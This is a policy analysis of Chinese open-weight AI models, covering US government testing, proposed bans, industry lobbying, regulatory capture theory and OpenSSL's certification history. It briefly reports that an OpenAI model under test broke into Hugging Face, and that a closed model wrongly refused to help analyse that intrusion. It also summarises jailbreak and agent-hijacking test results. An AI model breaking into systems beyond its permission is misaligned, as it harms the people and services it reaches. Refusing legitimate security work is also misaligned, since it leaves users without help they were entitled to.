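Some of the best public figures on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models by token volume were open, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

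The 70% figure isn't Chinese developers' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it and excludes purchases made directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Tokens also differ in price. If customers bought a million output tokens of GLM-5.3 for $4.40 and a million of GPT-5.6 Sol for $30, each model would have half the tokens, but GLM-5.3 would bring in only 13% of the revenue.

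OpenRouter's data also excludes private copies, so it probably undercounts the use of open models. Download counts could capture some of this use, but a single download may be used by a whole company or not at all.

In Mozilla's survey, which was not limited to OpenRouter users, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with many using both. But the survey doesn't separate Chinese models from American ones. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, so some of the open-model use is experimental.

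The obvious attraction of Chinese open models is their price. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, which relied on figures from Artificial Analysis, developers could get coding abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 from GLM-5.2 for as little as a quarter of the cost. CAISI's tests cast doubt on that similarity, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses more of them per job. The discount can also shrink, as it did when DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level. Mozilla counts this as the first rise in list price by an open developer.

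American companies use these models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a group of start-ups urged the White House in July not to restrict the models because they were so widely deployed in Silicon Valley. The start-ups had an interest in keeping their suppliers, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Z.ai.

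A company may turn to a Chinese open model because a closed model refuses a legitimate request, not only because of price. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes a case in which an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. The company then successfully used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own servers.

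None of this evidence measures how many customers would switch to a Chinese model if review delayed an American one. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Any rise in GLM-5.2's use at that time could have come from Fable 5's removal or from GLM-5.2's price or novelty, and no published figures separate these causes.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

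CAISI doesn't need a Chinese developer's permission to test a model once the weights are public. By August 2026 it had published five reports on Chinese open models. In the first, published in 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

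Later reports covered Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since added an entry on GLM-5.3 to its list of publications.

The GLM-5.2 report shows what a buyer can learn. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. As in the Kimi K3 tests, it measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards off. These are some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in per cent:

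| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (developing attacks, public) | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (translating software into another programming language, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

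Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private software test. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was about 6 points on the public software test and 36 points on PortBench. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. PortBench may also be a harder test, but outsiders can't check because CAISI keeps it private.

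The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It did resist every public "agent hijacking" attack that was tested. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. A company that wants a model to handle its email would find that result useful, and Z.ai had not published any like it.

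### Do the tests inform buyers or protect American sellers?

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the reports correct an imbalance, because Chinese developers publish much less about their models' risks than American ones. Cloud companies haven't supplied the missing information. Microsoft once announced that it had tested DeepSeek-R1, but its documentation now states that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model.

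There are reasons to be wary of CAISI as a tester. CAISI, now called CAISSI, has a mandate that includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In July, a source familiar with government discussions told Axios of a push to draw attention to security weaknesses in Chinese models instead of banning them, according to *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

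CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 called it probably the most capable open model at its release and noted its good results on hijacking, so the report doesn't read as promotion for American labs. The larger problem is which models get a public report. All of the 2026 model assessments on NIST's list concern Chinese open models. They include comparison scores for American closed models, but when CAISI tests those models before release, it doesn't publish an equally detailed account of their weaknesses.

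The safeguard comparison is also uneven. CAISI tested the American models with the filters and other system-level safeguards that the public gets, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai applies to its hosted service. This is the right way to judge what an attacker could do with the weights. The results are less useful to a hospital assessing a version of GLM-5.2 that a cloud company runs with its own filters.

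The reports can also arrive too late to help early buyers. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, 31 days after the model came out (NIST, 2026). *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but the results stayed inside the government for months. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 took only a week, though it based its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark.

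### The restrictions that Washington has considered

In summer 2025 the Commerce Department drafted rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, and circulated them within the administration. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked the rules, according to Axios. They also stopped proposals to add several Chinese labs to the Entity List (a trade blacklist), to issue an intelligence advisory against their models, and to make American hosts liable for security breaches.

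US officials again considered restricting Chinese AI companies in 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, senior officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese open-model developers. They backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report.

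Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government had still not put Chinese open-model companies on the list over the copying of American models. The main step since then came in November, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The restriction could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the ones already published.

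The Entity List probably would not have stopped them either. It restricts what Americans export to a listed company, whereas model weights go from the company to Americans. Axios described a listing as effectively cutting off American access, but Z.ai is already on the list under its former name, Zhipu, and American coding platforms have still integrated its models. Hugging Face also relied on one in an emergency.

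The Commerce Department's programme for foreign information technology might be a better fit, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends using it once there is enough test evidence. The department could use it to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. It used these powers in 2024 to prohibit the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in 2025 against a whole category, connected-car technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. If the department followed the Kaspersky example, it would have to name developers such as Moonshot one at a time. A category-wide rule would let officials define which models and uses to restrict, and they could draw on test results to write the definition.

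### Could platforms and cloud companies enforce a ban?

MacCarthy wants to enforce his proposed ban through download sites and cloud companies. The usual objection is that copies spread too fast for a ban to work. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that people share published weights around the world "in minutes" and that a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy replies that governments also outlaw guns and copyright infringement, although some people break those laws.

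Both have a point, as the size of Kimi K3 shows. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which can be downloaded in a little over six hours at one gigabit per second, or in less than four minutes at 100 gigabits per second. A ban imposed a day after release would therefore be too late to keep the weights out of circulation. But few people own machines that can run such a model, so most users would have to rent them, and the largest cloud companies are American.

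Kimi K3's licence gives the US government another way to restrict the model. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use Kimi K3 commercially. A large American host would therefore need a deal with a Chinese company, which the government could forbid much more easily than it could find private copies. Smaller models under permissive licences would be harder to control.

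A ban enforced in this way would mainly affect start-ups, hospitals and software companies, because they use well-known hosts and obey the law. It would be much less effective against a criminal group with stolen computing power or a foreign government with its own. The ban would therefore provide little defence against hacking, the June order's main concern. It would also greatly restrict competition by removing some of the cheapest rivals to American closed labs from the US market, while companies elsewhere kept using them.

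MacCarthy would limit the ban to models that fail, so the choice of test matters. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes requiring every model, American or foreign, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before it can enter the market. It calls stricter treatment of Chinese models alone "a smokescreen for protectionism". China already screens foreign models before they can serve its public, but it screens them for political content.

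*Test, Standardize, Restrict* also proposes common standards for all models, but these would include a measure of ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. There is a security argument for this, because the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. But a test of political answers could exclude a Chinese model that was no more dangerous than its American rivals, which would pass almost automatically.

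### Government purchasing and an agreement with China

Congress has focused on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that depends on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would direct the Pentagon to ban models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Both were still proposals when Zhou described them in mid-October.

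The Senate provision also covers "derivative models", which developers make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a restricted model, or by training on its outputs. This could matter a lot to small American developers. For example, a security start-up that spent six months improving GLM-5.3 could not sell the result to the Pentagon, even if it passed every safety test. Competitors that started from Nvidia's or Reflection's weights would gain an advantage. Some private customers that also supply the Pentagon might stop using Chinese models to be safe. The provision might be hard to enforce, because officials would have to establish what a company had trained its model on.

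None of these measures reaches servers in countries that don't cooperate. MacCarthy accepts this and looks to an agreement with China, starting with narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that the United States would have more bargaining power if all models had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market, and that exempting open models gives up that power. His argument is plausible for Alibaba, which has a large international business, but less so for a developer that publishes its weights for free and earns little from American customers.

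Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier if both countries had frontier open models. Otherwise China would be giving up something the United States doesn't have, and could see the proposal as an attempt to damage its AI industry. If he is right, slowing American open developers would also weaken the American position in the talks.

Beijing may restrict open models for its own reasons. In July it was reportedly considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including open weights (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). If it imposed them, American companies could lose access to the next Kimi or DeepSeek model regardless of US policy, though they would keep the versions they had already downloaded.

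## Who wants which rule, and is it regulatory capture?

Most of the companies lobbying Washington over open models would profit from the rule they recommend. The closed labs that want open models tested compete with those models, and Nvidia, which opposes early restrictions, sells the chips that open models run on. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, think closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture.

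Sacks's charge concerns rules that burden open developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who counts as capture any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a company can also capture a regulator by winning an exemption.

### Why a company might want regulation

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. They may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors or help in fixing prices. They may also want the state to hold back substitutes for their product and promote complements, which are goods people buy with it. In Stigler's example, butter producers would like the state to discourage margarine and encourage bread.

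Stigler's main evidence was the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Trucks threatened the railways less in states where the average rail journey was longer, and those states allowed heavier trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, but to 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the railway. The number of stations a truck serves does not affect how much it damages roads. But states with better roads and more trucks on farms also allowed heavier loads, so the railways were not the only influence.

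Open models compete with Anthropic's products but increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Stigler's theory of regulation therefore predicts that Anthropic will favour regulatory burdens on open models and that Nvidia will oppose them.

Fifty years after Stigler's article, a critic in ProMarket thought its most famous line claimed too much. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms because they cope better with its costs. A review that favours closed labs is therefore not necessarily the result of regulatory capture.

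*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a leading firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

Suppose a closed lab can do an office task for $8, and companies that host open models can do it equally well for $10. The lab also charges $10 and sells 100 million tasks a year. A safety rule then adds $1 per task to the lab's cost and $3 to the hosts' cost. The hosts can no longer charge less than $13 without losing money, so the lab can charge $13 too. Even if it sells a fifth fewer tasks, its annual profit rises from $200 million to $320 million.

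| | Lab's cost per task | Price | Tasks sold | Lab's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $8 | $10 | 100 million | $200 million |
| Rule adds $1 for the lab and $3 for the hosts | $9 | $13 | 80 million | $320 million |
| Rule adds $3 for both | $11 | $13 | 80 million | $160 million |

The customers pay for this, spending an extra $240 million on the tasks they still buy. The lab gains only if enough of them stay. If its sales fell to 50 million tasks, it would be back at $200 million.

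Pre-release review is different because much of its cost is fixed. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory dealt with costs that rise with output. Suppose the lab and an open developer each pay $2 million for a review, and the cost of performing a task stays the same. While the open model stays on the market, its hosts still charge $10 per task and the lab is $2 million worse off. The lab profits only if the expense drives the open developer out. If the next cheapest option cost $11 and the lab still sold 95 million tasks, it would earn $283 million after paying for the review.

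But the next cheapest option may well be a Chinese open model at $10. In that case, the lab could not raise its price and would gain little from the American developer's exit. To profit from review in this way, a closed lab would also need to keep Chinese models out of the market.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how rules that serve an industry win public support. As a government economist in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle was surprised that some companies feared he might remove costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and profit from laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the same laws on moral grounds, which politicians can cite to justify them.

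R Street Institute, an American think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who support a rule on moral grounds. That would make the closed labs the bootleggers, who profit from it. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by a former regulator, shows that the theory also applies to deregulation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". That gives him a public-spirited reason to oppose restrictions that would also cost Nvidia sales.

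### What companies asked for in summer 2026

Officials responded to Kimi K3's release in July by considering sanctions and bans on Chinese open models, which set off the main round of lobbying. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open weights, on 24 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft coordinated the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by 2 August.

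James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, wrote that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This is true only if Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 does not count as a frontier model. Still, most of the group would clearly gain from wider use of open models.

Nvidia has the most obvious interest. Open models spread demand for its chips beyond a handful of large AI developers (Reuters, *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). The letter also asks the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and some of the money spent on that would probably go on Nvidia's chips.

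The other signatories include Microsoft, which offers open models on its cloud service, and Meta, which publishes its own. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which also signed, invest in start-ups that can use open models to avoid paying the closed labs' prices. Y Combinator's Luther Lowe told Reuters that a crackdown would be bad for "little tech". Reflection, another signatory, would bear the cost of any review of its models.

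Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends).

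Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and all three measures could hold back its competitors. Amodei acknowledged that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect US labs from competition, but denied that this was his goal. He also thought a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses.

Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, made the case against Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), three days before Amodei's post. He argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that rules built for a company of Anthropic's size would keep out a ten-person start-up. He compared this to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market.

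Amodei's post partly answers Miller, because in it he welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. But a start-up that reached the frontier would still have to pay.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, and it was not among the letter's first signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google both signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. OpenAI publishes some weights itself, and its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The company wants a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but had not explained how open models would fit into it.

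The two labs also backed different versions of an AI safety bill in Massachusetts. The version Anthropic backed required independent tests every six months, public reports on the findings and penalties for companies that did not comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Both companies sell closed models and could afford the tests, so their business model alone does not explain which rule each prefers.

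### What the July letter leaves open

The July letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but they support evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They do not mention the June order or government review of open models before release.

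A company could sign the letter because it considers a 30-day review a premature restriction, or because it thinks this kind of evaluation makes a ban unnecessary. Microsoft, a leading signatory, had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so it had no general objection to government tests.

The letter does lean against review in one phrase, where it asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A government that waited for harm before acting could not then take the weights back. But the signatories may simply have meant that officials should not assume closed models are safer. The Chinese news site 观察者网, relaying a Bloomberg story in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), goes further than the letter supports when it describes nearly the whole American technology industry as opposed to restrictions such as mandatory review.

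Amodei agreed with the signatories that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to put in place. He wanted to use testing to answer such questions.

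### Why a motive does not refute an argument

A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its argument, but it does not make the argument wrong. Anthropic benefits when people worry that nobody can recall published weights, but the worry is correct, and Nvidia concedes the point in its letter. Hugging Face did turn to a Chinese open model after an American closed one refused to help it investigate a break-in, and that is true even if it helps Nvidia sell chips.

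Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim. Suppose a closed lab would call open models dangerous whether or not they were. Its warning is then not evidence either way, so someone who had put the chance of serious danger at 30% should neither raise that estimate because of the warning nor lower it because the lab stands to profit.

Statements that go against a company's interest are more informative. Examples include Amodei's opposition to a ban that would have protected Anthropic and the signatories' admission about the risks of open weights. But both statements were fairly easy to make, since much of the industry already opposed a ban and the risks were well known.

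In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's security argument sound in principle, and also found that a rich lab could absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. It thought a capability threshold should exempt smaller developers, but that AI labs should not set the threshold alone.

### Looking for capture on both sides

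Better evidence would come from the rules and how officials wrote them. Capture is more likely if a rule is much stricter or laxer than the risk warrants, if the companies that benefit helped draft it, or if exemptions go to influential companies rather than to those with the least dangerous products.

Anthropic proposes mandatory testing of the most capable models. This is not obviously stricter than the risk warrants, because a published model can help attackers for years. A low threshold would make the rule too strict, since it would cover models like Reflection's Beam that offer attackers little they don't already have. Anthropic's post does not give a threshold, so it is too early to call the proposal excessive.

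The August framework's exemption for open models is harder to justify on grounds of risk, because it affects only open models capable enough to exceed the threshold. It has probably done little harm so far, because American open models still trail the best closed ones, but the case for it weakens as they catch up.

The closed labs' role in drafting looks more suspicious. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic suggested edits to the August framework, and by October Anthropic was circulating its own AI bill in Congress. Consultation is weak evidence of capture, though, because officials who lack technical knowledge have to ask those who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that in AI these are mostly the dominant companies, which have a stake in the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can happen without corruption, and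 that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to competition.

The framework also doesn't look like the result of a plan to raise rivals' costs, because it placed its burdens on the three labs that had seen the draft and exempted their open-model competitors. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) called the exemption a setback for Amodei. The labs may still have obtained easier terms for themselves, since capture can make rules too weak as well as too strict, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the edits.

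Industry influence on AI rules is common. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. But a case can fit a pattern without having changed a rule, so the count does not measure how often companies got their way.

Industry influence may explain the open-model exemption better than it explains anything the closed labs obtained. Mitchell reported that Jensen Huang met with Trump and two cabinet secretaries. Those meetings took place in the week before officials briefed companies on the exemption. By then, more than 200 companies had signed the July letter. Reuters later described the exemption as a win for Nvidia and other supporters of open models.

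Huang's standing with the president became clearer in November, when Nvidia's board reinstated him after he resigned over a personal scandal. Trump and Vice President Vance intervened on his behalf because they believed he alone protected American open models, according to unnamed sources in Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026). *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) emphasises a different motive, the fear of economic damage if Nvidia faltered.

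But the administration may have wanted the exemption anyway, since its 2025 AI Action Plan already favoured open models. PYMNTS covered a reported plan to bring frontier-level open models into the framework. That plan is also evidence against regulatory capture, because Nvidia would presumably have opposed it. There is no sign yet that officials have carried it out.

The public evidence of regulatory capture is somewhat stronger for the exemption than for Anthropic's call for testing. The exemption is already policy, does not match the risk, and followed high-level contact with a company that benefits from it, whereas mandatory testing is still a proposal. Neither case is proven. Publishing the framework, as a coalition of 28 organisations asked in September, would not prove either, because the final text would not show which company had asked for what. Finding that out would require the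 labs' edits and the records of Huang's meetings.

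## What did government testing do to competition in other industries?

The August framework is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on competition, but governments have tested other products for decades. The closest comparison to an open AI model is OpenSSL, a free encryption library that needed a US government certificate before federal agencies could use it. Its history is well documented, although nobody has measured how the testing changed sales. Researchers have measured the effects of rules for medical devices, drugs and personal data, but those markets have less in common with AI.

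### OpenSSL's five years of testing

US federal agencies and their contractors generally have to use encryption software that meets the FIPS 140 standard. A commercial laboratory tests the software, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with a Canadian security agency, reviews the results and issues a certificate. *Case Study* (Wheeler, 2013), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains that the system rested on the assumption that sellers would pay for the tests and then charge the government more. OpenSSL did not fit this assumption because anyone can download it for free.

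The first sponsor, a Pentagon medical supply programme, wanted to avoid buying proprietary software. It would have had to pay $200,000 to $500,000 for software that it needed for only a few years, according to Route Fifty's *Open Source stacks shake up government security certifications* (2006). Certifying OpenSSL instead cost about $85,000, and Hewlett-Packard and two smaller organisations helped. The real cost was probably higher, because the laboratory kept working when the money for testing ran out after the first year (Hoover, *OpenSSL gets hard-fought revalidation*), and volunteers did much of the work.

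A validation normally took a few months at the time, but OpenSSL's took five years. One reason was that the CMVP was used to testing hardware and finished programs, whereas many OpenSSL users build their own copy from the source code. The director of the testing laboratory said that nobody had certified a program in source form before. The developers had to invent a way for the software to check that its own code was unaltered.

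The CMVP issued OpenSSL's certificate on 19 January 2006 and withdrew it four days later. It issued another in March but suspended it in June, so agencies that already had the software could keep using it but others could not buy it. The CMVP revoked the certificate on 14 July, then changed the revocation back to a suspension four days later. OpenSSL finally got a usable certificate on 6 February 2007.

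### Did competitors cause the delay?

John Weathersby, who ran the non-profit group managing the validation, blamed companies that sold rival products. The CMVP let anyone raise concerns, and it or the laboratory had to address each one. Weathersby told Hoover that competitors had used this process to wage a "FUD campaign" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). One complaint alleged that OpenSSL contained communist code, because a developer in Russia had worked on it. Officials had blacked out many of the complainants' names, but Weathersby said some documents showed they were proprietary vendors. The vendors Hoover contacted declined to comment. Wheeler, who relied largely on private interviews, also found that competing vendors had challenged the validation.

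These companies had a clear motive, because a free certified alternative threatened their income from licences. Agencies were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, on licences for certified proprietary tools, according to Computerwoche's *OpenSSL security validation encryption tool uncertain*.

However, a competitor's complaint can still be correct. Route Fifty's *Open Source encryption module loses FIPS certification* (2006) gives a technical reason for the June suspension, namely questions about how the certified part of OpenSSL interacted with software outside it. Steve Marquess, the project's technical lead, did not accuse the officials of bad faith. In *FIPS 140-2 Validation Revoked*, he wrote that "a less dedicated bureaucracy would have found excuses to punt", and he later told Hoover that the scrutiny had improved the software. The process would have been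 slow without the competitors, but they probably delayed it further.

Marquess also thought openness made OpenSSL an easier target, because competitors could study its code while their own stayed secret. This would apply to open AI models too, but only once their weights are public. The August framework also has no known way for competitors to file complaints about a particular model.

### A certificate for one fixed version

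When OpenSSL received its certificate in 2007, the certified code was more than three years old and the developers had already released a newer version. Schneier (2007) observed in *OpenSSL Now FIPS 140-2 Certified* that software development cycles are faster than certification cycles.

George Adams, chief executive of the competing encryption company SSH Communications Security, had predicted this problem. He told Computerwoche that open-source software changes constantly and that any change to the certified code would make it uncertified. Marquess replied that OpenSSL's security policy guaranteed that users had an unmodified copy. That addresses unnoticed changes but doesn't help a user who needs to change the code. Even small changes were expensive. When the developers did little more than rearrange files in 2006, the laboratory retested the whole program, as Hoover reports in *OpenSSL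 may see revalidation soon*.

The rule sometimes worked against security. In late 2007 developers found a vulnerability in the certified code but could not patch it in the usual way, according to a message from Marquess that Metzger (2007) forwarded in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*. The CMVP effectively revoked the certificate while the developers worked out a fix that it would accept. Six years later, academics found a bug that stopped one of the certified random-number generators from working at all. Marquess wrote in an OpenSSL bug report that the software had passed the official algorithm tests several hundred times with the bug in it. The project did not fix the bug, partly because any change would have needed retesting and partly because NIST had by then disowned that generator.

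The problem continues. OpenSSL began validating version 3.1.2 in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists five security flaws, found during the wait or since, that affect the certified code, and gives a workaround for each. One workaround is to avoid a certain type of digital signature if an attacker could be running software in the same data centre. A newer version, 3.5.4, had passed its laboratory tests by October 2025 but was still waiting for the CMVP's final review the following summer.

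OpenSSL reduces the need for retesting by certifying only a small core of encryption functions, which in 2012 was about a sixth of the whole library. Most newly discovered flaws fall outside the core, and the developers can fix those without a new test. An AI developer can't divide a model in this way. A model's abilities are spread across its weights, so fine-tuning it for hospital use could also change how well it can hack.

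If the government certified AI models as it certifies encryption software, a customised model would lose its certificate. Buyers who needed the certificate would then lose one of the main reasons to choose an open model, which is the freedom to customise it. Closed labs would also have to retest their updates, but each lab controls how often it updates a model, while thousands of people may modify an open one.

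### Who finally paid

After 2007 the certified version became outdated again, and many agencies and companies wanted a new one. Each hoped somebody else would pay, since everyone could use the result. For example, if ten agencies would each gain $100,000 from a certificate that costs $333,000, their combined gain would be three times the cost, but any agency that paid alone would lose $233,000.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ended this standoff in 2010. It had built OpenSSL-based software for Android phones and could not put it into long-term use without a certificate. DARPA agreed to fund a full validation on two platforms (combinations of processor and operating system). Marquess told Wheeler that the validation "would never have even started" without DARPA's money. More than a dozen sponsors, including four government agencies, took part, mostly to add platforms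 they needed. The validation took 18 months instead of the planned 12, and by August 2013 the certificate covered 63 platforms.

In 2015 Marquess was looking for a sponsor again, and he estimated in OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-2* that the next validation would cost about a third of a million dollars and could take two years or more. Only five of more than 2,400 validations under the standard had been based on open-source software, he wrote, and all five had US government agencies among their main sponsors. He added that closed-source validations were relatively easy "even when the code is exactly the same".

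That comparison is the best evidence that the process itself favoured proprietary products. Companies could copy OpenSSL's code, put their own name on it and get a certificate faster than the people who had written it. Marquess called the validations "a crapshoot" and said that anyone with enough money could submit the same product several times to improve the odds. Most of this evidence comes from Marquess, who made his living from OpenSSL validations, so it would be better to have figures from the CMVP as well.

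Several companies offered to pay for OpenSSL's next certificate in exchange for temporary exclusive use of the result. SafeLogic, a small encryption company, agreed in 2016 to sponsor it without that condition, according to CyberScoop's *SafeLogic saves the day for feds’ use of OpenSSL*. Its chief executive, Ray Potter, said that otherwise all but the biggest technology companies would have been pushed out of the federal market. A new generation of the software received a certificate in August 2022, when OpenSSL (2022) thanked the project's sponsors.

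Large companies still get their own certificates for software built on OpenSSL. In late November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) included separate OpenSSL products from Canonical, Oracle, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and SAP. Similarly, if AI buyers started to demand tested models, a cloud company could pay to have its hosted copy of an open model tested and charge extra for it, while the developer that published the weights earned nothing.

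### Medical devices: being first was slow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the FDA's approval times for the first device of a new type with those for the next company's device of the same type, using data on approvals from 1977 to 2007.

The first company's device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the second company's. That implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for the second. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

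The technical novelty of a device explained little of the difference. Approval became faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from officials and companies working out what the tests should be. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first in a new device market. This may be because they could not afford the longer wait, although they may avoid new markets for other reasons too.

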